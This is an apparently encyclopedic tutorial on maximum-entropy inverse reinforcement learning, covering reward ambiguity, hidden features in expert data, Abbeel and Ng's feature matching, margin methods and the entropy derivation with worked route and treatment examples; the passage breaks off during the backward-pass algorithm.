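# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and apparent randomness in expert choices

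## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. It is the inverse of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a designer supplies a numerical reward and a program learns, largely by trial and error, to collect as much of that reward as it can. In IRL, the agent whose behaviour is recorded is also called the expert, and the observer is the person or program that infers a reward from the record.

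*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the maximum-entropy form of IRL as the most popular one. This form treats the agent's choices as partly random, but it is not obvious what the randomness represents. The expert may make mistakes or vary their choices on purpose, or the observer may miss something that the expert saw. This difficulty is part of the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour and does not depend on the maximum-entropy method.

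### States, actions, rewards and policies

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a driver on a congested freeway while another car tries to merge from a ramp. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the two cars. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as braking or accelerating gently. The *transition probability* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that state $s'$ comes next when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The next state is uncertain because the driver does not control the other car, which may speed up or hang back.

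The *reward function* $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of these numbers over time. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the total. States, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

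A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state. When the agent follows a policy, the result is a *path*, that is, a sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. Its probability is the chance of the starting state, $I(s_0)$, multiplied by the probability of every later step. For a path of $k$ steps,

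$$p(\tau) = I(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{k-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Both the agent and the world contribute to this product, the agent through $\pi$ and the world through $T$. The *value* of a state under a policy is the average discounted total of reward that the agent collects from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

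An action also has a value, written $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, which is the average total reward when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ afterwards. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value in any state. In each state, an agent with an optimal policy takes an action with the highest value.

One more term matters a great deal later. A *feature* is a measured property of a state or action on which the reward may depend, such as the distance to the car ahead. Most early work on IRL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

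$$r_\theta(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(s,a),$$

where each $\phi_i$ is a feature and each weight $\theta_i$ measures how much the agent cares about it. The observer then has to find only $d$ weights, instead of a separate number for every state and action. The saving has a price. If the agent cares about some property that is not on the list, and that the listed features do not stand in for, no choice of weights will give the true reward.

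### Ng and Russell's problem

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer knows the whole decision process except the reward. The observer also knows the agent's policy or, in the case Ng and Russell considered more realistic, has only a finite set of paths that the policy produced. The task is to find the reward function that the agent is optimising, on the assumption that its behaviour is optimal.

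*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) quotes two reasons from the original work on inferring a reward from behaviour. The scientific reason is that reinforcement learning offers "potential models for human and animal learning", and such models need a reward that nobody can observe directly. The practical reason is that inferring a reward can be easier than writing one by hand. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an engineer who wrote a reward for driving would have to list everything that matters on the road and specify exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. It is easier to record people driving and infer the weights. Rawat and Rust report that Google engineers have since done something similar for route choice, fitting a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and that the resulting recommendations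 improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

Ng and Russell argued for inferring the reward rather than just copying the expert's policy because the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi explain that a policy is suited to one particular environment, so even a small change in the transition probabilities, such as from a wetter road, can make it useless. The reward still applies, and the machine can work out a new policy from it. This advantage depends on the inferred reward being right, or close to it. A wrong reward may fail in the very conditions for which the engineer wanted it, whereas a copied policy at least reproduces what the expert did in familiar ones.

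### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Suppose the reward is zero for every state and action. Every policy then has value zero, so every policy is optimal. A careful driver and one who steers into a barrier are equally optimal under this reward. An observer who requires only that the reward make the expert's behaviour optimal could therefore choose the zero reward without looking at what the expert did.

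Ng and Russell's own test for optimality makes the point exactly. Take a finite set of states, let the reward depend on the state alone, and call the expert's action in every state $a_1$ (a matter of labelling). Let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, let $R$ be the list of rewards, and let $V$ be the list of state values under the expert's policy, which solves $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

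$$P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V \quad \text{in every state.}$$

The left side is the average value of the next state after the expert's action, and the right side is the same average after the alternative. So the condition requires only that the expert's action lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any other action leads to. Any constant reward, including $R = 0$, meets this condition because it makes the two sides equal. If a more sensible $R$ meets it, so does $2R$, and so does the sum of any two rewards that meet it.

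Inferring a reward from behaviour is an *ill-posed* problem because it has no unique answer. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many rewards may fit the same policy, and not all of the differences between them are harmless. Gleave and Toyer observe that some change the optimal policy only in states that the expert never visited, where there is no recorded behaviour to distinguish the rewards.

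Ng and Russell ruled out the zero reward by adding a criterion beyond optimality. Among the rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal, they preferred the one under which the expert's action beats the next best action by the widest margin. The zero reward has a margin of zero, so it ranks below any reward with a positive margin. They capped the size of the rewards so that the margin could not grow without limit, and added a penalty that favours small rewards concentrated in few states. They acknowledged that this is a heuristic. It also makes the strong assumption that the expert's action in each state is clearly better than the alternatives, which rarely holds in records of real experts.

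### The same state, different actions

Unless a reward is specially built to produce ties, one action in each state has a higher value than the rest, and an optimal agent takes it every time. Ties can occur, but a slight change in the reward breaks them, which is what Rawat and Rust mean by calling the best action "generically" unique. Yet different people act differently in states recorded as the same, and so does the same person on different days.

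If the best action in a state is $B$, an optimal agent takes $A$ with probability zero, so a single recorded $A$ makes the whole record impossible under that reward. Rawat and Rust call this statistical degeneracy. The observer cannot rank the candidate rewards by how well they explain the data, because all of them, except those with exact ties between actions, give the data probability zero.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how such a record can arise. Doctors choose between treatments A and B. A is better for patients with low blood pressure, who make up 25% of the total, and B is better for patients with high blood pressure. The doctors know this and always choose correctly, but the observer's dataset leaves out blood pressure. In a thousand cases, the observer finds about 250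 patients on A and 750 on B, with nothing to tell the two groups apart.

No one in this story acts at random. The true state has two parts, $s = (x, \tilde{x})$, where $x$ is what the dataset holds and $\tilde{x}$ is the blood pressure. As a function of $s$ the doctors' policy is deterministic. As a function of $x$ alone it becomes an average over the part that the observer cannot see:

$$\pi(A \mid x) = 0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.25.$$

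A *hidden feature* is a variable, such as blood pressure in this example, that the agent uses to choose but that is missing from the observer's record.

If the doctors are exactly optimal and the record contains everything they knew, then A and B must be equally good, since an optimal agent mixes only between actions that tie. For this one-step decision, that is equivalent to the zero reward again, and it doesn't explain the 25% figure, because an indifferent doctor might just as well have chosen A half the time. In practice, then, the observer has to drop one of the two assumptions.

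Conventional IRL drops the assumption that the doctors chose optimally. It concludes that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. To accept this, the observer must believe that the record includes every relevant difference between the patients. The alternative is to drop the assumption that the record is complete and conclude that the doctors chose well, using information missing from the dataset. This requires trusting the doctors, as Benac and colleagues do in their own work.

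Both explanations predict the same 250 and 750, so more records of the same kind cannot show which is right. But a machine that maximises the first reward would give B to everybody, including the quarter of patients for whom A is better, while a machine built on the second would take a blood pressure reading first.

Trusting the record is a substantive assumption that people tend to make without argument, though it can seem cautious because it adds no hidden variables. In Arora and Doshi's formal definition of the IRL problem, the observer sees every path perfectly. That is reasonable for car positions in a simulator, but for hospital data it amounts to claiming that whoever designed the database foresaw everything a doctor might act on. Trusting the doctors has a different weakness, which is that it can justify any behaviour. A hidden variable that simply listed each doctor's choices in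 advance would make any sequence of treatments look optimal, even a bad one.

### Who lacks the information

The blood-pressure case assumes that the doctors saw the reading. Benac and colleagues distinguish it from *partial observation*, where the agent and the observer both lack some part of the state. The two are easy to confuse because a variable is missing from the dataset in both cases, but they affect behaviour differently.

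Suppose nobody measured the patients' blood pressure. A doctor then knows only that a quarter of such patients have low pressure. If the two possible mistakes are equally costly, the best policy is to give B to everyone, and the record shows B a thousand times out of a thousand. A quarter of the patients do worse than they might have, so the outcomes vary. The choices do not. Ignorance that the agent shares with the observer gives an optimal agent no reason to treat similar cases differently. (A doctor who remembers last week's reading is another matter. If the dataset omits that reading, it is a hidden feature like any other.)

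*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) builds this division into a formal model and adds a complication. In the model, the expert sees only some of the variables missing from the dataset. The reward depends on these variables, which may be missing because of imperfect logging or because they are part of the expert's own knowledge. The variables that the expert does not see, such as fluctuating operating costs, have no direct effect on the reward but disturb both the states and the actions. In a model like this, some of the variation in the recorded actions comes from disturbances that the expert never saw, so it does not reflect the expert's reasons, however much we trust the expert.

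The agent may also know less than the observer assumes. Steinhardt and Evans, writing about IRL as a way for machines to learn human values, describe a person who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they like walking and miss that they wanted a drink. Their other example is a person who takes a drug widely known not to work. This person may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

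## Matching the expert's feature counts

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that an observer can do as well as an expert without knowing what the expert wants, provided the reward is a weighted sum of features that the observer can measure. Their method guesses at the weights while searching for a policy that produces, on average, the same amount of each feature as the expert's behaviour does. Such a policy is guaranteed to do as well as the expert even if the guessed weights are wrong.

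### Feature expectations and the guarantee

The *feature expectation* of a policy is the average discounted total of each feature along the paths that the policy produces:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The feature expectation is a list of $d$ numbers, one per feature, which many writers call feature counts. Suppose one feature equals 1 when a car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A driver who never leaves the right lane has a count of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ for this feature. A driver who is there with probability 0.6 at every step has a count of 6. To estimate the expert's feature expectation $\mu_E$ from recorded paths, the observer adds up the discounted features along each path and averages the totals.

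If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the weights come outside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t, a_t)\right] = \theta \cdot \mu(\pi),$$

where the dot means that each weight multiplies its own count and the products are summed. Everything about a policy that bears on its average reward is therefore in these $d$ numbers. Two policies may pass through quite different states, but if their counts agree, they earn the same.

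The guarantee follows in one line. Let $\theta^*$ be the expert's true weights, and suppose the observer has found a policy $\pi$ whose feature expectation lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's. Then

$$|\theta^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - \theta^* \cdot \mu_E| = |\theta^* \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu_E)| \le \|\theta^*\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \epsilon.$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two lists of numbers is at most the product of their lengths. The second holds because Abbeel and Ng cap the length of $\theta^*$ at 1. The cap loses no generality, since multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which choices are best. The argument uses no other property of $\theta^*$, so the result holds for all such weights at once.

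An observer who knows nothing about the weights must match the expert's feature counts to guarantee that the policy earns as much as the expert. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe matching as both necessary and sufficient. If the counts differ by $\Delta = \mu_E - \mu(\pi)$, the expert's weights might point in the direction of $\Delta$, and the expert would then earn more than the policy by the full length of $\Delta$.

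Abbeel and Ng compare the learned policy with the expert's policy, not with the best possible one. They assume that the expert tries to maximise the reward "without necessarily succeeding", and their proof does not require the expert to succeed. If the expert is mediocre, a policy that matches the expert's performance is equally mediocre.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof needs the reward to be linear in the features so that the weights can be taken outside the average. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the observer can choose the features. With a single feature for the distance to the next car, losing ten metres would count the same at any distance, which is wrong for driving. In their driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng divided the distance into ten features, each with its own weight. With one feature for every pair of state and action, any reward is linear, but the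 observer must then match how often the expert took each action in each state, so the features no longer reduce the number of quantities to match. The assumption is still common. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) uses a version of it for action values, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) relies on it to extend feature matching to very large populations of interacting agents.

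The feature list must also be complete. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward contains a term that the features do not express, the policy falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest value of that term, so the bound is useful only when the term is small. In the blood-pressure example, a policy that gives treatment A to a random quarter of the patients matches the doctors' counts of A and B exactly but picks the wrong treatment for 37.5% of patients.

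The observer also needs the transition probabilities, or a simulator that follows them, to compute the feature expectation of a policy that nobody has yet carried out. This requirement is easy to meet for a simulated car, but for patients the observer would have to estimate how each treatment changes their condition, and any error in the estimate would carry over into the feature counts.

Finally, the recorded paths must be numerous enough for their average to lie close to $\mu_E$. With features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that

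$$m \ge \frac{2d}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

paths suffice for a shortfall of at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The bound is very cautious. They tried the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features and $\gamma = 0.99$, where 30% of moves went astray. The algorithm did not know the reward and had only sample paths from an optimal expert. For a 95% chance of a shortfall no larger than 5% of the highest conceivable total, the formula asks for about 400,000 paths. In the experiment, a few were enough to come close to the expert. A program that simply repeated the expert's action in every state it had on record, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more.

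### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

To find a matching policy, the observer alternates between guessing a reward and solving for the behaviour that would be best under it:

1. Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and compute its feature expectation $\mu_0$.
2. Find the weights $\theta$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin $t$. In symbols, $t = \max_\theta \min_j \theta \cdot (\mu_E - \mu_j)$.
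3. If $t \le \epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the optimal policy for the reward $\theta \cdot \phi$.
5. Compute the feature expectation of this new policy, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

The observer now has a collection of policies, none of which need match the expert by itself. The observer can look through them and choose one by hand, or mix them. To mix them, the observer finds the proportions $\lambda_j$ for which $\sum_j \lambda_j \mu_j$ comes closest to $\mu_E$, draws one policy with these probabilities at the start of each path, and follows it to the end. The mixture's feature expectation is this weighted average, so it lies within $\epsilon$ of the expert's and the guarantee applies.

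In the doctors' case, one feature records that a patient received A and the other that a patient received B, so $\mu_E = (0.25, 0.75)$. Suppose the first policy gives everyone A, so that $\mu_0 = (1, 0)$. The gap is $(-0.75, 0.75)$, and the widest margin, about 1.06, comes from weights of about $-0.71$ on A and $0.71$ on B. Under these weights the best policy is to give everyone B, with $\mu_1 = (0, 1)$. When the algorithm returns to step 2, any weights that favour B score the doctors below the policy of always giving B, and any that favour A score them below the policy of always giving A. The widest margin is therefore zero, which the observer gets by setting both weights to zero or to any other equal values, so the final reward favours neither treatment. The algorithm stops, and a mixture of one quarter "always A" and three quarters "always B" matches the doctors' feature counts exactly.

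Abbeel and Ng warn that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. They point out that step 2 is the problem a support vector machine solves, which is to find the boundary that separates two groups of points by the widest gap. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post comparing their algorithm with another proposal, accordingly treats the guessed reward as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far. The next policy is the one that looks most like the expert according to this classifier. A guessed reward can distinguish the expert from other policies without resembling anything the expert cares about.

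### Two minutes of driving

The main demonstration in 2004 was a simulated highway. The car moved at 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or leave the road on either side. Five features described the car's position across the road, and ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each recording. The table gives some of the results for a "nice" style, which avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and a "nasty" style, which hit as many cars as possible. The feature counts are shares of driving time.

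| | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: demonstration | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 |
| Nice: learned policy | 0.0001 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 |
| Nice: inferred weight | −0.0767 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 |
| Nasty: demonstration | 0.1167 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 |
| Nasty: learned policy | 0.1332 | 0.1045 | 0.3196 | 0.5759 |
| Nasty: inferred weight | 0.2340 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 |

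The collision weights have the expected signs. The feature counts match fairly closely for the nice driver but only loosely for the nasty one, whose imitator spent about a third less time in the middle lane.

The demonstrations of two other styles had the same collision count, 0.0600. In one, the driver stayed off the road on the right and came back to hit cars in the right lane. In the other, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored the traffic, so the crashes were incidental. The inferred weight on collisions was 0.1079 for the driver who meant to crash, the largest of the six weights that Abbeel and Ng list for that style. It was 0.0094 for the driver who ignored the traffic, whose weight on being in the middle lane was 0.8126. This suggests that the full set of counts can carry information about motives that one count alone does not. The evidence is not conclusive, because the theory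 does not guarantee anything about the weights and Abbeel and Ng picked each policy by inspection. Nobody had specified a true reward for any of the styles, so they also could not measure how well the learned policies did on it.

### What matching leaves open

Matching feature counts doesn't determine a policy, because many policies share the same counts. This ambiguity is in addition to the one the zero reward showed, that many rewards fit one policy. For example, a driver might spend 60% of the time in the right lane and 40% in the left. One imitator could choose a lane at random at every step, with those probabilities. Another could stay in the right lane throughout six trips in ten and in the left lane throughout the other four, the kind of mixture that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produces. If the lanes are the only features, both imitators match the driver, and so does any blend of the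 two. The driver may have done neither, and moved left only to overtake.

These imitators earn the same reward on average but not on each trip. If only the right lane earns reward, the imitator that picks a lane for the whole trip collects either the maximum or nothing, while the one that keeps changing lanes collects about 60% of the maximum every time. The guarantee covers only the average. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) sets the stricter target of matching the whole distribution of total reward, and extends it to unknown rewards that are linear in known features.

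Ziebart and colleagues observe that when the demonstrated behaviour is suboptimal, matching it requires a mixture of policies, and many different mixtures will do. The reason can be seen by plotting the feature expectation of every possible policy, mixtures included, as a point. These points form a convex shape, and a policy that is optimal for some weights $\theta$ lies on its surface, as far as possible in the direction of $\theta$. If the expert's point lies inside the shape, some nearby policy earns more under $\theta$, unless $\theta$ gives all policies the same total, as zero weights do. An expert inside the shape is therefore not optimal for any informative reward. This is true of the doctors, whose point $(0.25, 0.75)$ lies on the line between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

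Abbeel and Ng's algorithm gives no principled reason to prefer one matching mixture to another, and the mixture it returns can depend on the initial policy. Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among all those that match the counts.

### Margin methods

A different response is to insist that the expert be clearly better than the alternatives, and to choose the reward accordingly. Ng and Russell's preference for the widest gap between the expert's action and the next best one was an early version. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, developed the idea for whole paths. Write $f(y)$ for the feature counts of a path $y$, and let $y_i$ be the $i$-th of $n$ demonstrations. In its simplest form, their problem is to find

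$$\min_{\theta,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \cdot f(y_i) + \xi_i \ \ge\ \max_{y}\,\bigl[\theta \cdot f(y) + L_i(y)\bigr].$$

The loss $L_i(y)$ measures how far the path $y$ departs from the demonstration, for example by the number of places it passes through that the expert avoided. The demonstration must outscore each path by a margin that grows with this loss. The observer can use the slack $\xi_i$ to relax this rule for the $i$-th demonstration, with a penalty set by $C$.

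Ratliff and colleagues applied the method to route planning for outdoor robots, using features from a satellite image. From one example path along a road, the planner learned to follow roads in a part of the map it had not seen, and from one example path through the trees, it learned to hide in the trees. They also objected that feature matching rests on strong assumptions. A policy that matches all the counts has to do as well as the expert under every linear reward, which is a demanding requirement if the aim is only to reproduce the expert's route. Their own method does not assume that the expert is maximising any reward.

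Slack is meant to deal with imperfect experts. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, note that Abbeel and Ng's step 2 may return nothing but zero weights when the expert is suboptimal, and that slack makes an informative answer possible. But informative need not mean right, as the doctors' records show. Let the loss be 1 for choosing the treatment that the doctor did not, and let $g$ be the weight on B minus the weight on A. For $g$ between $-1$ and 1, each record of B needs slack $1 - g$ and each record of A needs slack $1 + g$, so the average is

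$$0.75\,(1 - g) + 0.25\,(1 + g) = 1 - 0.5\,g.$$

This falls until $g = 1$ and rises afterwards. If $C$ is large enough, the observer therefore concludes that B is better by the full margin and treats every A as an error. The observer would reach the same conclusion if the doctors had chosen A for 10% or 40% of patients. Ratliff and colleagues also allow a penalty on the square of the slack, which gives $g = 0.5$ here. This value changes with the share of patients given A, so the weights do depend on that share. Even then, the planner gives B to everyone, because it outputs a single best plan without probabilities.

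Ziebart and colleagues say the weakness appears in such cases, where no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and significantly better than every alternative. They consider this quite frequent, and say that the behaviour may be imperfect or the planning model may capture only part of the relevant state. The doctors' model leaves out part of the state, but careless doctors who chose A for a quarter of identical patients would have produced the same apparent randomness and the same reward weights.

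In practice the failure is a matter of degree. Ziebart and colleagues fitted Ratliff's method to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested it on 7,403 further trips. On average, the predicted route shared 75.29% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.38% for a model that assumed every driver took the fastest route. The features covered road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. A driver who left the predicted route may have chosen badly, or may have known about roadworks or a passenger's wishes, neither of which was in the data.

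## Maximum entropy over whole paths

Many distributions over paths have the same feature counts, and some of them are absurd. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals with a driver who avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges. That model would include a strong preference for doing everything on a single trip, which nothing in the record supports. Maximum-entropy IRL looks for the distribution that matches the counts and adds as little else as possible.

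### Jaynes's principle

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the underlying rule in 1957, as a general way to set probabilities on partial knowledge. Write down what you know as constraints and, among all the distributions that satisfy them, take the one with the highest entropy. The entropy of a distribution $p$ over paths is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{\tau} p(\tau)\log p(\tau).$$

The entropy of a distribution over paths is zero when one path is certain. It is largest when all paths are equally probable, where it equals $\log n$ for $n$ paths. Maximizing entropy without constraints therefore gives every path the same probability, and adding constraints moves the distribution away from equality only as far as needed to satisfy them.

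Jaynes used the maximum-entropy rule to rederive the standard formulas of statistical mechanics, treating them as the best estimates for someone who knows only a few averages about a physical system. An observer who knows only an expert's average feature counts is in a similar position. On this reading, the probabilities describe what the observer knows, and whether they also describe the agent is a separate question.

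### From entropy to a reward

As before, let $f(\tau)$ be the feature counts of the path $\tau$ and $\mu_E$ their average over the recorded paths. (A trip ends at its destination, so no discount factor is needed.) Ziebart and colleagues pose the problem

$$\max_{p}\ -\sum_{\tau} p(\tau)\log p(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\tau} p(\tau) f(\tau) = \mu_E, \quad \sum_{\tau} p(\tau) = 1.$$

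To solve it, attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint: $\theta_i$ to the $i$-th feature count, and $\lambda$ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. This gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\tau} p(\tau)\log p(\tau) + \theta\cdot\Bigl(\sum_{\tau} p(\tau) f(\tau) - \mu_E\Bigr) + \lambda\Bigl(\sum_{\tau} p(\tau) - 1\Bigr).$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to the probability of each path is zero:

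$$-\log p(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0.$$

So $p(\tau)$ equals $e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}$ times the constant $e^{\lambda - 1}$, which is the same for every path. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the constant has to be one over the sum of the exponentials:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau')}.$$

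The sum $Z(\theta)$ is called the *partition function*. Entropy is strictly concave in the probabilities, so no other distribution that meets the constraints has entropy as high.

The problem contained only entropy and feature counts, yet its solution ranks paths by a weighted sum of features, $\theta\cdot f(\tau)$. This sum is the total along the path of the linear reward $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, with the multipliers as its weights. The reward interpretation is also justified because, for fixed $\theta$, the distribution $p_\theta$ maximises average reward plus entropy. It therefore describes an agent that collects this reward and receives a bonus for spreading its choices. Gleave and Toyer, who derive a closely related version, more cautiously call this interpretation "(somewhat) justified".

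Under this formula, paths with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a path $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable. Every possible path has nonzero probability, so a single odd choice no longer makes the record impossible. The zero reward no longer fits every record, because it now predicts equal probabilities for all paths, and most records contradict that. For the doctors who gave treatment A to a quarter of their patients, the formula requires $e^{\theta_B-\theta_A} = 3$, so B's weight exceeds A's by $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. On the same record, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm ended with equal weights.

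Gammelli and colleagues note that this simple form holds only where each action has one certain result. Road networks fit that description well enough, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left.

### Three routes

Suppose three routes lead to the same place, with 0, 1 and 2 left turns, and drivers average 0.6 left turns per trip. If a share $q$ of drivers take the route with two left turns, a share $0.6 - 2q$ must take the route with one and $0.4 + q$ the route with none. Any $q$ from 0 to 0.3 fits the average. The shares taking the routes with 0, 1 and 2 left turns are 40%, 60% and 0% when $q = 0$, and 70%, 0% and 30% when $q = 0.3$.

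The maximum-entropy shares are proportional to $1$, $x$ and $x^2$, where $x = e^{\theta}$. Matching the average means

$$\frac{x + 2x^2}{1 + x + x^2} = 0.6, \quad \text{or} \quad 1.4x^2 + 0.4x - 0.6 = 0,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.527$ and $\theta = \log x \approx -0.64$. The partition function is $1 + 0.527 + 0.278 = 1.805$, and dividing by it gives probabilities of 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154. Their entropy is 0.975, against 0.673 and 0.611 for the two extremes.

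The record determines both the size and the sign of the weight. Doubling the weight would lower the predicted average to 0.32 left turns, which is below these drivers' average. If they had averaged exactly one left turn, equal shares would have matched the record and the weight would have been zero.

The real shares could be 70%, 0% and 30%. The model would then assign a probability of 29% to a route that nobody takes. Maximum entropy does not prevent this, because it uses only the average. An observer who has the route frequencies can see the misfit and look for a feature that explains it.

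The principle does protect against the worst case. Gleave and Toyer mention a justification based on a game in which a forecaster announces probabilities and an adversary picks the true distribution from those consistent with the data. The forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The maximum-entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case average loss. Here its average loss is 0.975 for every permitted $q$, because the logarithm of each route's probability depends linearly on its number of left turns, and the average number of left turns is fixed. A forecaster who announced 70%, 0% and 30% would have an average loss of only 0.611 if those probabilities were right, but an infinite loss if any driver took the middle route.

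### The same answer from maximum likelihood

A statistician might ignore entropy, assume the exponential formula from the start, and choose the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. For $m$ recorded paths, the average log probability is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(\tau_i) = \theta\cdot\mu_E - \log Z(\theta).$$

The recorded paths affect this expression only through their average counts. Differentiating $\log Z(\theta)$ gives the average counts that the model itself predicts, so

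$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mu_E - \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau) f(\tau).$$

The gradient of $L(\theta)$ is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. It is zero exactly when they match, which is the constraint in the entropy problem, so the two methods give the same distribution. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) also reaches this result from the entropy problem. It eliminates the path probabilities from the Lagrangian and obtains a function to minimise over the weights, $\log Z(\theta) - \theta\cdot\mu_E$, which equals $-L(\theta)$.

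Repeatedly adding the gradient to the weight also gives an algorithm for fitting it. At a weight of zero, the three-route model's expected number of left turns per trip is 1 and the recorded average is 0.6, so the gradient is $-0.4$. Successive steps give weights of $-0.40$, $-0.54$, $-0.60$ and $-0.62$, approaching $-0.64$. While the expected number is too high, each step lowers the weight, making routes with more left turns less probable, until the counts match. Since $L$ is concave, the search cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum. Because the final counts match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies.

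Exact matching is unwise when the counts come from few trips. If no recorded driver turned left, the best-fitting weight on left turns would fall without limit. Ziebart and colleagues cite a proof by Dudík and Schapire that tolerating a small error in each count is equivalent to penalizing the absolute value of each weight, more heavily when its count is less certain.

The likelihood view allows nonlinear rewards, such as the output of a neural network. Gleave and Toyer point out that the entropy argument no longer applies to such rewards, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

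### Adding up paths without listing them

Both $Z(\theta)$ and the expected counts are sums over all paths, and there are far too many paths to list. For example, a row of 21 junctions with two roads between each neighbouring pair has 40 roads but more than a million routes from one end to the other. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the paths by working junction by junction, once backwards from the destination and once forwards from the start.

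The three routes run from a start $A$ to a destination $B$. At $A$, a driver can go straight to $B$ or turn left to a junction $J$. At $J$, the driver can go straight or turn left, and both roads lead to $B$. With the weight found above, going straight contributes a factor of $e^0 = 1$ and each left turn contributes a factor of $e^{-0.64} = 0.527$.

The *backward pass* computes $Z_s$, the total weight of all routes from each place $s$ to the destination:

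1. Set $Z_B = 1$ at the destination and 0 everywhere else.
2. For each road out of $s$, multiply its own factor by the $Z$ of the place it leads to. Add these products to get $Z_s$, and repeat until the values settle. Here $Z_J = 1 + 0.527 = 1.527$ and $Z_A = 1 + 0.527 \times 1.527 = 1.805$, the same partition function as before.
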